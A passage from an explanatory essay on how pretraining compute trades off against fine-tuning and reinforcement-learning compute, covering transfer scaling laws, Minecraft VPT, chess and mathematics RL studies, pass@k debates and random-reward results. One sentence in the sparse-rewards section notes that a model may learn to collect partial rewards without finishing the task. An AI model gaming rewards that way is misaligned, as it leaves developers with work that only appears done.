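Each task saves S − a, so pretraining breaks even after P / (S − a) tasks. The formula applies only when S is larger than a, because if adapting the base model takes as much compute as training from scratch, no number of tasks will make up for the compute used in pretraining.

Suppose pretraining takes P = 1 unit of compute, adapting the model to each task takes a = 0.02, and training for each task from scratch takes S = 0.5. The value of S is made up, but a is realistic, since *EngGPT2* reports roughly 235,000 GPU-hours of pretraining and 4,000 of post-training, a ratio of 1.7%. The break-even number is 1/0.48, or about 2.1 tasks, so pretraining saves compute if there are at least three. Two tasks would take 1.04 with pretraining and 1.00 without, three would take 1.06 and 1.50, and a hundred would take 3 and 50.

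With a = 5.7, the ratio that Cursor's figures imply for Composer 2.5, sharing the base model hardly matters. The average cost per task is P/k + a:

| Tasks sharing the base model | Average cost per task, a = 0.02 | Average cost per task, a = 5.7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.02 | 6.70 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 6.03 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 5.80 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 5.71 |

Spreading the pretraining compute P over more tasks can cut the average compute per task by a factor of up to 51 when the ratio a is 0.02, but by at most 15% when a is 5.7. In that sense, a high ratio counts against the rule that new goals need little compute, because each new goal with such a ratio needs a large amount of its own.

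The 5.7 figure doesn't show that pretraining contributed little, because it doesn't measure S, the compute needed to learn a task from scratch. Pretraining would save compute overall by the fourth task if S were 6, and on the first if S were above 6.7. For a coding agent, S is probably above 6.7 or close to it, since a developer starting from random weights would presumably have to train on a huge amount of code and text before reinforcement learning could work, which amounts to pretraining. If pretraining is the only practical way to learn the task, S equals P + a, and pretraining breaks even after exactly one task.

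S can also be so large that nobody could train the model from scratch. The break-even number then approaches zero, but it has little use because the alternative it assumes couldn't exist. In this case pretraining makes the task possible, and the useful numbers are P and a.

S is the compute a from-scratch model needs to catch up with the pretrained one. Few papers measure it in a form that fits the formula, because that requires training both models to the same performance. *Tadpole* (2026), on models pretrained to simulate three-dimensional physical systems, reports GPU-hours for every stage. The largest model took 2,300 GPU-hours to pretrain and 280 (12% as many) to adapt to predicting how a system changes over time. For the medium-sized model, full fine-tuning and training from scratch on that task each took 110 GPU-hours. Training typically ran for a fixed number of steps, so any benefit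 of pretraining would appear as a better result rather than as less compute, and runs of equal length can't measure S.

In practice, adapting a pretrained model may also sometimes take more compute than training from scratch (a > S). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares six models pretrained on brain recordings with EEGNet, a small conventional network. All the training runs on ten datasets took 4.9 GPU-hours for EEGNet and between 9.4 and 588 for the pretrained models. On any dataset where EEGNet is equally accurate, the pretrained models use more compute without improving accuracy. The totals cover several test conditions and more than one way of adapting the models, so they are only a rough guide to the compute needed for a single adaptation.

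### Counting the saving in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, did compare the two routes at equal performance, but they measured the difference in data. Working at OpenAI, they trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some models started from random weights, some from pretraining on English text, and some from pretraining on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each fine-tuned model, the researchers worked out how much additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same prediction loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed

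D_T = c × (D_F)^α × N^β,

where D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, N the number of parameters, and c, α and β are fitted constants.

| Pretraining data | c | α | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The exponent β was the same for both kinds of pretraining, so Hernandez and colleagues suspect that it depends only on the model architecture and the target data. They interpret α as a measure of how far the pretraining data is from the target data, with smaller values meaning closer. With pretraining on English text, β is about twice α, so making the model ten times larger helps about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

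In their main example, a 40-million-parameter model pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python did as well as one trained from scratch on roughly 1,000 times as much Python, though the fitted formula gives about 470 times. This multiplier shrinks as the fine-tuning set grows. Under the formula, it would be 6.6 times smaller with ten times as much Python.

Hernandez and colleagues left pretraining compute out of their comparisons, which is reasonable for someone who can download a finished model, but including it changes the result a great deal. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, compute is proportional to the number of characters, and the break-even number of tasks is the amount of pretraining text divided by D_T. The pretraining text came to 24 billion characters, and D_T in the example was between 140 and 300 million, depending on whether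 it comes from the formula or from the 1,000-fold figure. Pretraining would therefore have reduced total compute only after roughly 80 to 170 tasks of that size, because even a thousandfold saving on a very small training run is a small amount of compute.

In that example, pretraining mainly saved data. A developer with only 300,000 characters of Python can't replace the missing hundreds of millions by buying more GPU time. With a fixed amount of Python, the from-scratch models eventually stopped improving as they got larger, while the pretrained ones kept improving. S can therefore be unattainable because there are too few examples, even when the compute would be trivial.

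The English pretraining text might have contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if 0.3% of their pretraining text had been Python. To test whether hidden Python explained this result, the researchers added a known amount of Python, equal to 0.3% of the text. If hidden Python were the explanation, the effective amount of Python should have doubled, but it rose by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the effect was real transfer.

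Pretraining sometimes made the result worse. Models of about a million parameters, when trained on more than 100 million characters of Python, did better starting from random weights than from pretrained ones. Small pretrained models failed to catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that would normally bring a model of their size within 1% of its best performance. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification", meaning that pretraining had left the weights in a state from which further training could not fully recover. They had not tuned the fine-tuning settings to fix it, and they thought that large models might behave differently.

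*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a law that includes the amount of pretraining directly:

L = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E,

where L is the loss, p the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted separately from those above. Setting the loss with pretraining equal to the loss without it shows that pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data by

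[(G + A) / (G + A × p^−α)]^(1/β).

This multiplier does not shrink as the fine-tuning set grows, unlike the one in the 2021 law. It also has a ceiling, because G remains no matter how long pretraining lasts. If G is large compared with A, the model has to learn most of what the task requires from the task's own data, and longer pretraining won't much reduce the amount of fine-tuning needed.

Neither law covers reinforcement learning. Hernandez and colleagues measured only how well models predicted Python text, and they say it's unclear how far their results extend to supervised or reinforcement learning.

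### A task that reinforcement learning could not learn alone

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) compares reinforcement learning from random weights with the same method applied to a pretrained model in the video game Minecraft. The goal was to craft a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting a new game, using the same mouse and keyboard controls as a human player. A proficient player usually needs more than 20 minutes and 24,000 actions.

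The researchers pretrained a model on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet. The videos don't record which keys the players pressed, so the researchers hired contractors to play while software logged their actions. The researchers trained a separate model on 1,962 hours of this play to infer the actions from the images, then used that model to label the internet videos. The main model learned to predict the player's next action, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

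| Stage | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training the labelling model | 32 A100s for 4 days | 3,072 |
| Pretraining, 0.5 billion parameters | 720 V100s for about 9 days | 155,520 |
| Imitating contractors who built houses | 16 A100s for about 6 hours | 96 |
| Imitating videos of the early game | 16 A100s for about 2 days | 768 |
| Reinforcement learning, 248 million parameters | 80 GPUs for 6 days | 11,520, plus 8.2 million CPU-hours |

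Imitation fine-tuning took between 0.06% and 0.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, although it used A100s, which are newer and faster than the V100s used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning took 7.4% as many, but it used a smaller model that had half as many parameters and made half as many passes over the videos. Pretraining that model probably took about a quarter as many GPU-hours as pretraining the larger one, which puts the ratio nearer 30%. This excludes the 56,719 CPUs that mostly ran the game. At hypothetical prices of one cent per CPU-hour and $2 per GPU-hour, the CPUs would cost about $82,000, three and a half times as much as the GPUs.

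The agent could earn a reward for the pickaxe and for each item on the way to it. Starting from random weights, it still got almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, which is usually the first step. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and Baker and colleagues put the chance that a naive random policy manages this at 1 in 2⁶⁰. A full reinforcement learning run produced 16.8 billion frames, so it would take roughly 70 million runs to expect a single log, even if every frame began a new attempt in front of a tree.

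With the same reinforcement learning method, an agent that started from the pretrained model learned every step up to mining iron ore and building a furnace, but it never smelted the iron. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on early-game videos before applying reinforcement learning, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players given the same goal had success rates of 57%, 15% and 12% on these three steps.

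Reinforcement learning also needed a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Without it, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. Baker and colleagues think the agent lost other skills before it reached the point in the game where they would have earned a reward. Pretraining therefore helped partly by supplying behaviour that reinforcement learning could later find and strengthen.

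The experiment doesn't measure S. It shows that one method failed at one budget, and a different exploration method might do better. But the gap is too large to close by giving the same method more compute. The experiment also shows that the benefit of pretraining can go unseen until the model is fine-tuned. The model's performance before fine-tuning stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but further pretraining kept improving its performance after fine-tuning. The model made stone tools only when it was pretrained on the full 70,000 hours of video.

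All of the pretraining was on Minecraft, so the run is evidence about learning a goal in a familiar world. It doesn't show how well such a model would learn a different game.

### Robots

Robot developers also pretrain models and then fine-tune them, but they seldom publish the compute for both stages. *GR00T N1* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA model for humanoid robots, reports that pretraining the 2-billion-parameter version took about 50,000 H100 GPU-hours. It describes fine-tuning on a single A6000 workstation GPU but doesn't give the time. If fine-tuning took a week, it would have used about 0.3% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

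Robot researchers more often count demonstrations, because a person has to carry out each one. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) compares two policies on an insertion task. The first was pretrained on a large collection of human demonstrations recorded with handheld devices. The second started with a pretrained vision-language model, but the part that produces actions began from random weights. The first policy did better with 800 demonstrations of the task than the second did with 3,200. This fourfold reduction in demonstrations comes from adding movement data to general visual and language training, so the reduction compared with a completely untrained network could be larger.

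In *EgoScale* (2026), pretraining on a large body of human activity data improved average task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch, even though the data did not match the robot or its tasks. Adding a small amount of data that paired human and robot movements gave the best results overall. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the Toyota Research Institute used blind, randomised trials, which are rare in robotics, and found that policies pretrained on many tasks learned complex new ones from a fraction of the data that single-task policies needed.

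These results all favour pretraining, but none gives a break-even number, because the researchers were not trying to save compute. For a robot company, S and a are mostly hours of human demonstration, while P increasingly comes from recordings that need no robot. This is a good reason to pretrain even if total compute goes up.

### Dividing compute between the two stages in chess

The break-even formula treats P and a as independent, but longer pretraining may reduce the adaptation a task needs. Cursor, for example, found that lower pretraining loss led to higher rewards in reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues studied this relationship in chess, where they could run the whole sequence of training stages many times.

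They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 52 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only moves, written with a vocabulary of 81 tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on 33,000 chess puzzles with synthetic reasoning traces. To make each trace, they had a pretrained 200-million-parameter model propose several ways the game might continue, and joined these together as the "thinking" before the answer. The final stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every correct move in the solution and 0 otherwise. They removed from the pretraining data any game that passed through a position in the puzzle sets.

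Repeating reinforcement learning took a lot of compute, so the researchers ran it on only four model sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters), with 36 combinations of size and pretraining length. For a given model size and total compute budget, they compared switching to reinforcement learning early with pretraining for longer. They scored models by pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves the puzzle.

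At small budgets, the best plan was to spend nearly everything on pretraining. Starting reinforcement learning early left more compute for it, but not enough to make up for the weaker model. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% of total compute for the 20-million-parameter model. Ignoring the fixed SFT stage, the best adaptation ratio rose from about 5% to 47% with the same network and puzzles. The best ratio therefore depends on the developer's compute budget as well as the task.

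Shen and colleagues summarised the runs in a joint law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref),

where R is the pass@1 score, L the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C_RL the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The function f gives the score at that amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted f as an exponential curve that rises as pretraining loss falls, and g as a straight line in the logarithms of T and N.

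With the published constants, lowering the pretraining loss from 0.55 to 0.50 would raise the score at the reference amount from about 14% to 24%. The models' order by fitted score closely matched their order by pretraining loss, with a rank correlation of strength 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. Longer pretraining was associated with both a higher score and faster improvement. The correlation between the number of pretraining tokens and the gain per tenfold increase in compute was 0.84.

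The researchers tested the law by leaving out one run at a time and predicting it from the others. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to predict the pretraining loss, and 1.0 when they used the measured loss. Leaving out every run of the largest size gave an error of 4.8 points. The law predicts the shape of individual runs less well. When the researchers also had to predict the loss, the law's forecast for the median run was worse than using that run's average score, which they attribute to runs where the score hardly moved.

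According to the law, the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million, or adaptation ratios of roughly 25% and 39%. The predicted score is nearly flat around each optimum, so somewhat different divisions would do almost as well, and the upward trend is better supported than the exact percentages.

Scores can't keep rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, because they can't exceed 100%. For the smallest of the four model sizes, some runs went far enough to show signs of levelling off, so the researchers could estimate a ceiling for each. The ten estimates ranged from 12% to 47%, and models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings. If those estimates are right, no amount of this kind of reinforcement learning would bring the weaker models to a score of 40%. A developer aiming for that score would have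 to increase *P* before any finite *a* would be enough.

The study has no from-scratch comparison, such as reinforcement learning from random weights. Chess can certainly be learned that way, since DeepMind's AlphaZero learned it from self-play alone. In Go, AlphaZero played 140 million games, according to Hernandez and colleagues. The study's pretraining data consisted entirely of chess, so the results show how pretraining in one domain reduces the compute needed for further training in that domain. They don't show the benefit of spreading the compute used for general pretraining over many unrelated tasks.

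### A check in mathematics

To test whether the pattern extends to ordinary language, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages. They saved 14 versions during pretraining, the earliest after 10 billion tokens. They gave each version the same supervised fine-tuning and up to 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. On 500 held-out problems, lower pretraining loss again predicted a higher score after reinforcement learning, and versions with more pretraining again improved faster.

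These runs show how little the adaptation ratio can mean by itself. A full reinforcement-learning run involved about 3.1 million rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens each, including the prompt. Under the 8N rule, that is at most 8% of the compute for pretraining on 200 billion tokens, but up to 168% of the compute for pretraining on 10 billion. The model with the lower ratio performs better, although both received the same adaptation.

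This result comes from one model size and one training recipe, and Shen and his co-authors present it as early evidence. Their chess models are also tiny by current standards, and chess avoids much of what makes language hard, since a program can check every move exactly and the model needs no knowledge of the world. The researchers warn against using the fitted constants to predict how language models will behave. The fine-tuning stage also lacked a planned adjustment for longer inputs, which may have affected the chess results. A test with a corrected version gave better scores, especially for small models.

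### Which moves reinforcement learning promotes

Shen and colleagues also used chess to see what reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, had changed. Any position has only a few dozen legal moves, so they could calculate the probability that a model assigned to each one. They did this for a 50-million-parameter model before and during reinforcement learning, averaging over 128 reasoning traces per puzzle.

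Reinforcement learning made the model somewhat more decisive, raising the probability of the moves it already favoured, but this accounted for only 17% of the change in its move probabilities. If it were the only change, raising every old probability to the same power and rescaling should reproduce the new ones. The best-fitting power rose from 1.05 after 50 steps to 1.35 after 750.

The researchers therefore sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. On easy puzzles, training most often raised the probability of a correct move that was already among the model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5%. It also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already preferred, while the correct one stayed outside the top three.

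In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model assigned about 95% of the probability to a single wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised fine-tuning spread the probability over many moves, but the right one remained unlikely. During 750 steps of reinforcement learning, the right move became the most likely, although another wrong move kept a substantial share of the probability.

This mixture helps explain why reinforcement learning affected two scores differently. It improved pass@1 in every run, but for models larger than 20 million parameters it did little to raise pass@16, the share of puzzles solved in at least one of 16 attempts, and sometimes lowered it slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more. The reasoning traces show a similar limit. With training, the models considered more and better alternatives, but they did not look further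 ahead and still struggled with solutions longer than five moves.

The compute needed to reach a goal depends mainly on how likely the base model is to do the right thing at least occasionally. Reinforcement learning had correct answers to reward from the start on the easy puzzles, but few on the hard ones, where it used some of its compute to make the model more confident in its mistakes.

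## What happens when the pretrained model lacks the ability a task needs

In chess, reinforcement learning strengthened moves that a model already favoured and sometimes made moves more likely that it had almost never played. Researchers disagree about how much the second effect occurs in language models. If reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities, meaning that it makes a model reliably use what it learned in pretraining, then the compute that produced a skill was spent in pretraining, and the adaptation ratio understates how much the skill required. If it can also create abilities, adaptation compute is a better measure of what a skill requires, and developers can train for skills that the base model lacks.

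### One attempt or 256

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that its base model can't. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They reasoned that a model that had learned to solve new problems should stay ahead of its base model even when both get hundreds of attempts.

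"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each model had tens or hundreds of attempts at a problem. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts. The pattern was the same in tests on coding and visual problems.

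The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and measured both scores along the way.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
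| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base and trained models mostly solved the same problems. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these. The base model also assigned the trained model's solutions probabilities as high as those of its own most typical answers.

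A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can give a model new ways of reasoning, and that current reinforcement learning does not.

The runs were small, however. With 128 prompts per step, eight answers per prompt and at most 8,192 tokens per answer, 450 steps produce at most 3.8 billion rollout tokens. Qwen2.5 was pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens, so the adaptation ratio was below 0.03%, compared with 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and several hundred percent for recent coding agents. Yue and colleagues later reported the same pattern in a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a much stronger model that Mistral trained with reinforcement learning in 2025. This is some evidence that the pattern isn't limited to small models, but it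 doesn't show what happens when reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining.

### What pass@k can and cannot establish

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% when p is 1%, 23% when p is 0.1%, and 2.5% when p is 0.01%. A fall in pass@256 therefore means that success rates on some problems have become very low, not that they have reached zero. A language model gives some probability to every possible answer, so any model would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. A problem that a base model "cannot solve" may be one it solves once in 10,000 attempts.

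Lucky guesses can also inflate the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 23% of the problems at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024, the most attempts Yue and colleagues used. To check for this, they read each model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Coding is a stronger test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

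A high pass@256 is also of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right. Raising a success rate from 1% to 90% makes a model useful even if, by this measure, it adds no ability. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suggest comparing the trained model with a more practical baseline, the base model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which takes no training compute. They argue that the trained model should at least beat this baseline before anyone credits reinforcement learning with better reasoning.

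### Gains from random rewards

The most surprising evidence for elicitation comes from rewards that contain no information about the task. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, varying only the reward rule. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Attempts that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
| --- | --- |
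| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Those with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Those with a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half | 21.4 points |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

For Qwen, random rewards gave nearly three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. This did not hold for other model families. Two versions of OLMo 2 gained significantly only from correct rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with uninformative rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

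Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to Qwen writing Python code while reasoning, although it could not run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with random rewards. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, raising the share to 90% would have added about 8 points, and raising it to 100% would have added only 11.5. The increase in code therefore can't by itself explain the full 21.4-point gain.

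Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to strengthen a model's habits to GRPO's limit on how far one update may move a token's probability. The limit is relative to the token's probability before the update, so a 20% cap stops a token at 2% from rising above 2.4%, but never stops a token at 90% from becoming more likely, because it would reach 100% before the cap applied. On average, random updates therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do.

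Other researchers disagree. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems in Qwen's pretraining data and argues that mismatched prompts made the starting score look too low. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, includes evidence for this explanation. When shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model. The review also describes work that found the clipping effect too small to matter and reported gains in non-Qwen models, and it treats the question as open.

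Later experiments make it less likely that contamination is the only cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found large gains from incorrect rewards in Qwen3-8B, with weaker signs that training had activated memorised answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, saved at different points in its training, on the same cached rollouts with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, so the cause must be a difference between the checkpoints themselves.

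All these explanations attribute the gain to what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began. A run with random rewards takes as much compute as one with real rewards, so its adaptation ratio is the same, but random rewards contain no information about mathematics. Some of this competence can be brought out without any training. In the team's blog post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

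### Evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities

ProRL, a 2025 method from NVIDIA, tested whether longer reinforcement learning could give a model abilities it lacked. NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces, so the experiment can't fully separate new abilities from those R1 had supplied.

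Yuan, Chen and colleagues built a cleaner test for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026). They invented functions that transform strings of text, so the model could not have seen combinations of them in pretraining. They taught the model each function separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required applying one function to the output of another. The model learned to combine pairs of functions it had never seen together and to solve problems with longer chains than it had trained on.

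*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a partly conflicting result. Its problems chain algebra exercises so that each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts when supervised fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model could do every part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports less encouraging results. Reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed when a problem needed two skills together, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

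Training directly on combined tasks works better than training only on the individual skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that combined training also improves the individual skills, while training on those skills alone may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested combined training on models of up to 30 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on chains of three problems for models trained on either single problems or chains of two.

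| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on chains of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These gains are large, but they may not require a new ability, because somewhat more reliable steps could produce the whole improvement. If a model has to get three independent steps right, 40.3% accuracy on the chain corresponds to about 74% per step, and 69.4% corresponds to about 89%.

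*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of solutions instead of counting successes. In its task, Countdown, the model combines given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Each expression has a tree structure, and after reinforcement learning the model produced correct expressions with structures that had not appeared in training. Pass@k would not detect this, because it records only whether at least one answer was correct.

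Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has in new ways, if the model sometimes finds a combination on its own or has seen a few examples. There is little evidence that reinforcement learning teaches the underlying skills.

### When correct attempts are too rare

Reinforcement learning needs something to reward. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n rollouts contains at least one success is

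1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the model's chance of success on each attempt is p = 1 in 10,000 and it makes n = 16 attempts per task, about 0.16% of groups contain at least one success. In the rest, every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from them. A training step with 512 such tasks would contain, on average, less than one group the model could learn from.

The table shows the compute this takes, calculated with the counting rules for the earlier example of a model pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, with 8,000-token rollouts. The calculation includes only generation, at 2N per token, and holds the success rate fixed.

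| Success rate | Groups of 16 with a success | Rollouts per success | Compute for 1,000 successes, as a share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 10 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 100 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.0016% | 1 million | 53% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000016% | 100 million | 5,300% |

In practice, each success raises the success rate for the next attempt, so after its first successes a real run could use much less compute than the estimates in the lower rows. The first successes are still hard to get. At a rate of 1 in 100 million, even one would take about 5% of the pretraining compute. Two base models that both score zero on an ordinary test of a task can therefore need very different amounts of adaptation to learn it.

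Some training methods, such as the GRPO variant DAPO, discard groups of samples whose rewards are all equal and keep generating until the batch is full. Yue and colleagues reported that DAPO took three to six times as many samples per batch as other methods. DAPO raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@256.

Training on easier tasks is a better remedy. Suppose a task has four steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, so it completes the whole task once in 10,000 attempts. If it practises the steps separately, it succeeds often enough to learn. Raising its success rate on each step to 90% would raise the rate on the whole task to 66%, provided the model can combine the steps, which *OMEGA* shows is not guaranteed. Rewarding partial progress has a similar effect. If completing the first step earned a reward, 81% of groups would contain a rewarded attempt from the start. OpenAI rewarded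 its Minecraft agent this way. For both remedies, someone has to identify the steps and write a check for each. A model may also learn to collect the early rewards without finishing the task.

Demonstrations raise the success rate directly. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used them on five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts from the model at every training problem, with three random seeds, to find the problems it could barely solve or could not solve. They chose only 20 problems near this boundary, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and continued with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

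The method raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, averaged across AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. It also succeeded in 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed a test problem on all 256 attempts.

A few demonstrations can therefore help a lot, but finding the right ones takes compute. At three times 256 attempts, sorting one problem takes as much compute as training on it 12 times with 16 rollouts. Ordinary reinforcement learning had no teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the solutions alone. One of the starting models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% on a single attempt at AIME 2024, where DeepSeek had reported 86%, so part of the measured gain may be recovery from an unsuitable prompt or answer limit. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised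 pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did.

Demonstrations also require a person or model that can already do the task. A small model can learn from a larger model's demonstrations, but the developer of the strongest model in a field has to pay human experts to provide them, divide the task into easier ones, or generate enough attempts that some succeed by chance.

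### New facts and unfamiliar languages

Reinforcement learning is a poor way to teach facts, since a model will hardly ever guess a name that was absent from its training data. Supervised fine-tuning can supply the fact directly, but it can also increase false answers to other questions. Gekhman and colleagues, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions and varied the share of examples whose answers it could not already give. The model learned these examples much more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion. One explanation is that such examples teach a model to answer confidently whether or not it has the relevant knowledge.

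Later work got better results from a method closer to pretraining. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2024), Yang and colleagues tried to teach a model the contents of a small library of about 1.3 million tokens. They had a stronger model rewrite the material from many angles, producing several hundred million tokens, and continued pretraining on the result. Accuracy on questions about the library kept rising with the amount of synthetic text. Several hundred million tokens is about 0.01% of a 5-trillion-token pretraining run, so the compute was small, but the model needed to see each fact in hundreds of different wordings.

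A base model with little ability in a language has a bigger gap to fill, because it must learn vocabulary and grammar as well as facts. Developers usually return to large-scale prediction training, which took roughly a trillion tokens for the Indic model described earlier.

### Base models that have trained for too long

More pretraining normally makes adaptation easier, but there are exceptions. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. After the same kind of instruction tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had used 30% more pretraining compute. The paper found that long pretraining makes the parameters more sensitive to any change, so fine-tuning damages more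 of what the model had learned.

This seems to contradict the chess study and its check in mathematics, in which models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning. But the mathematics model, which also had a billion parameters, was pretrained on at most 200 billion tokens, about one-fifteenth as many as the longest OLMo run. Springer and colleagues also studied supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The problem is most likely to affect small models that developers train for very long to reduce the cost of running them.

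### What specialisation erases

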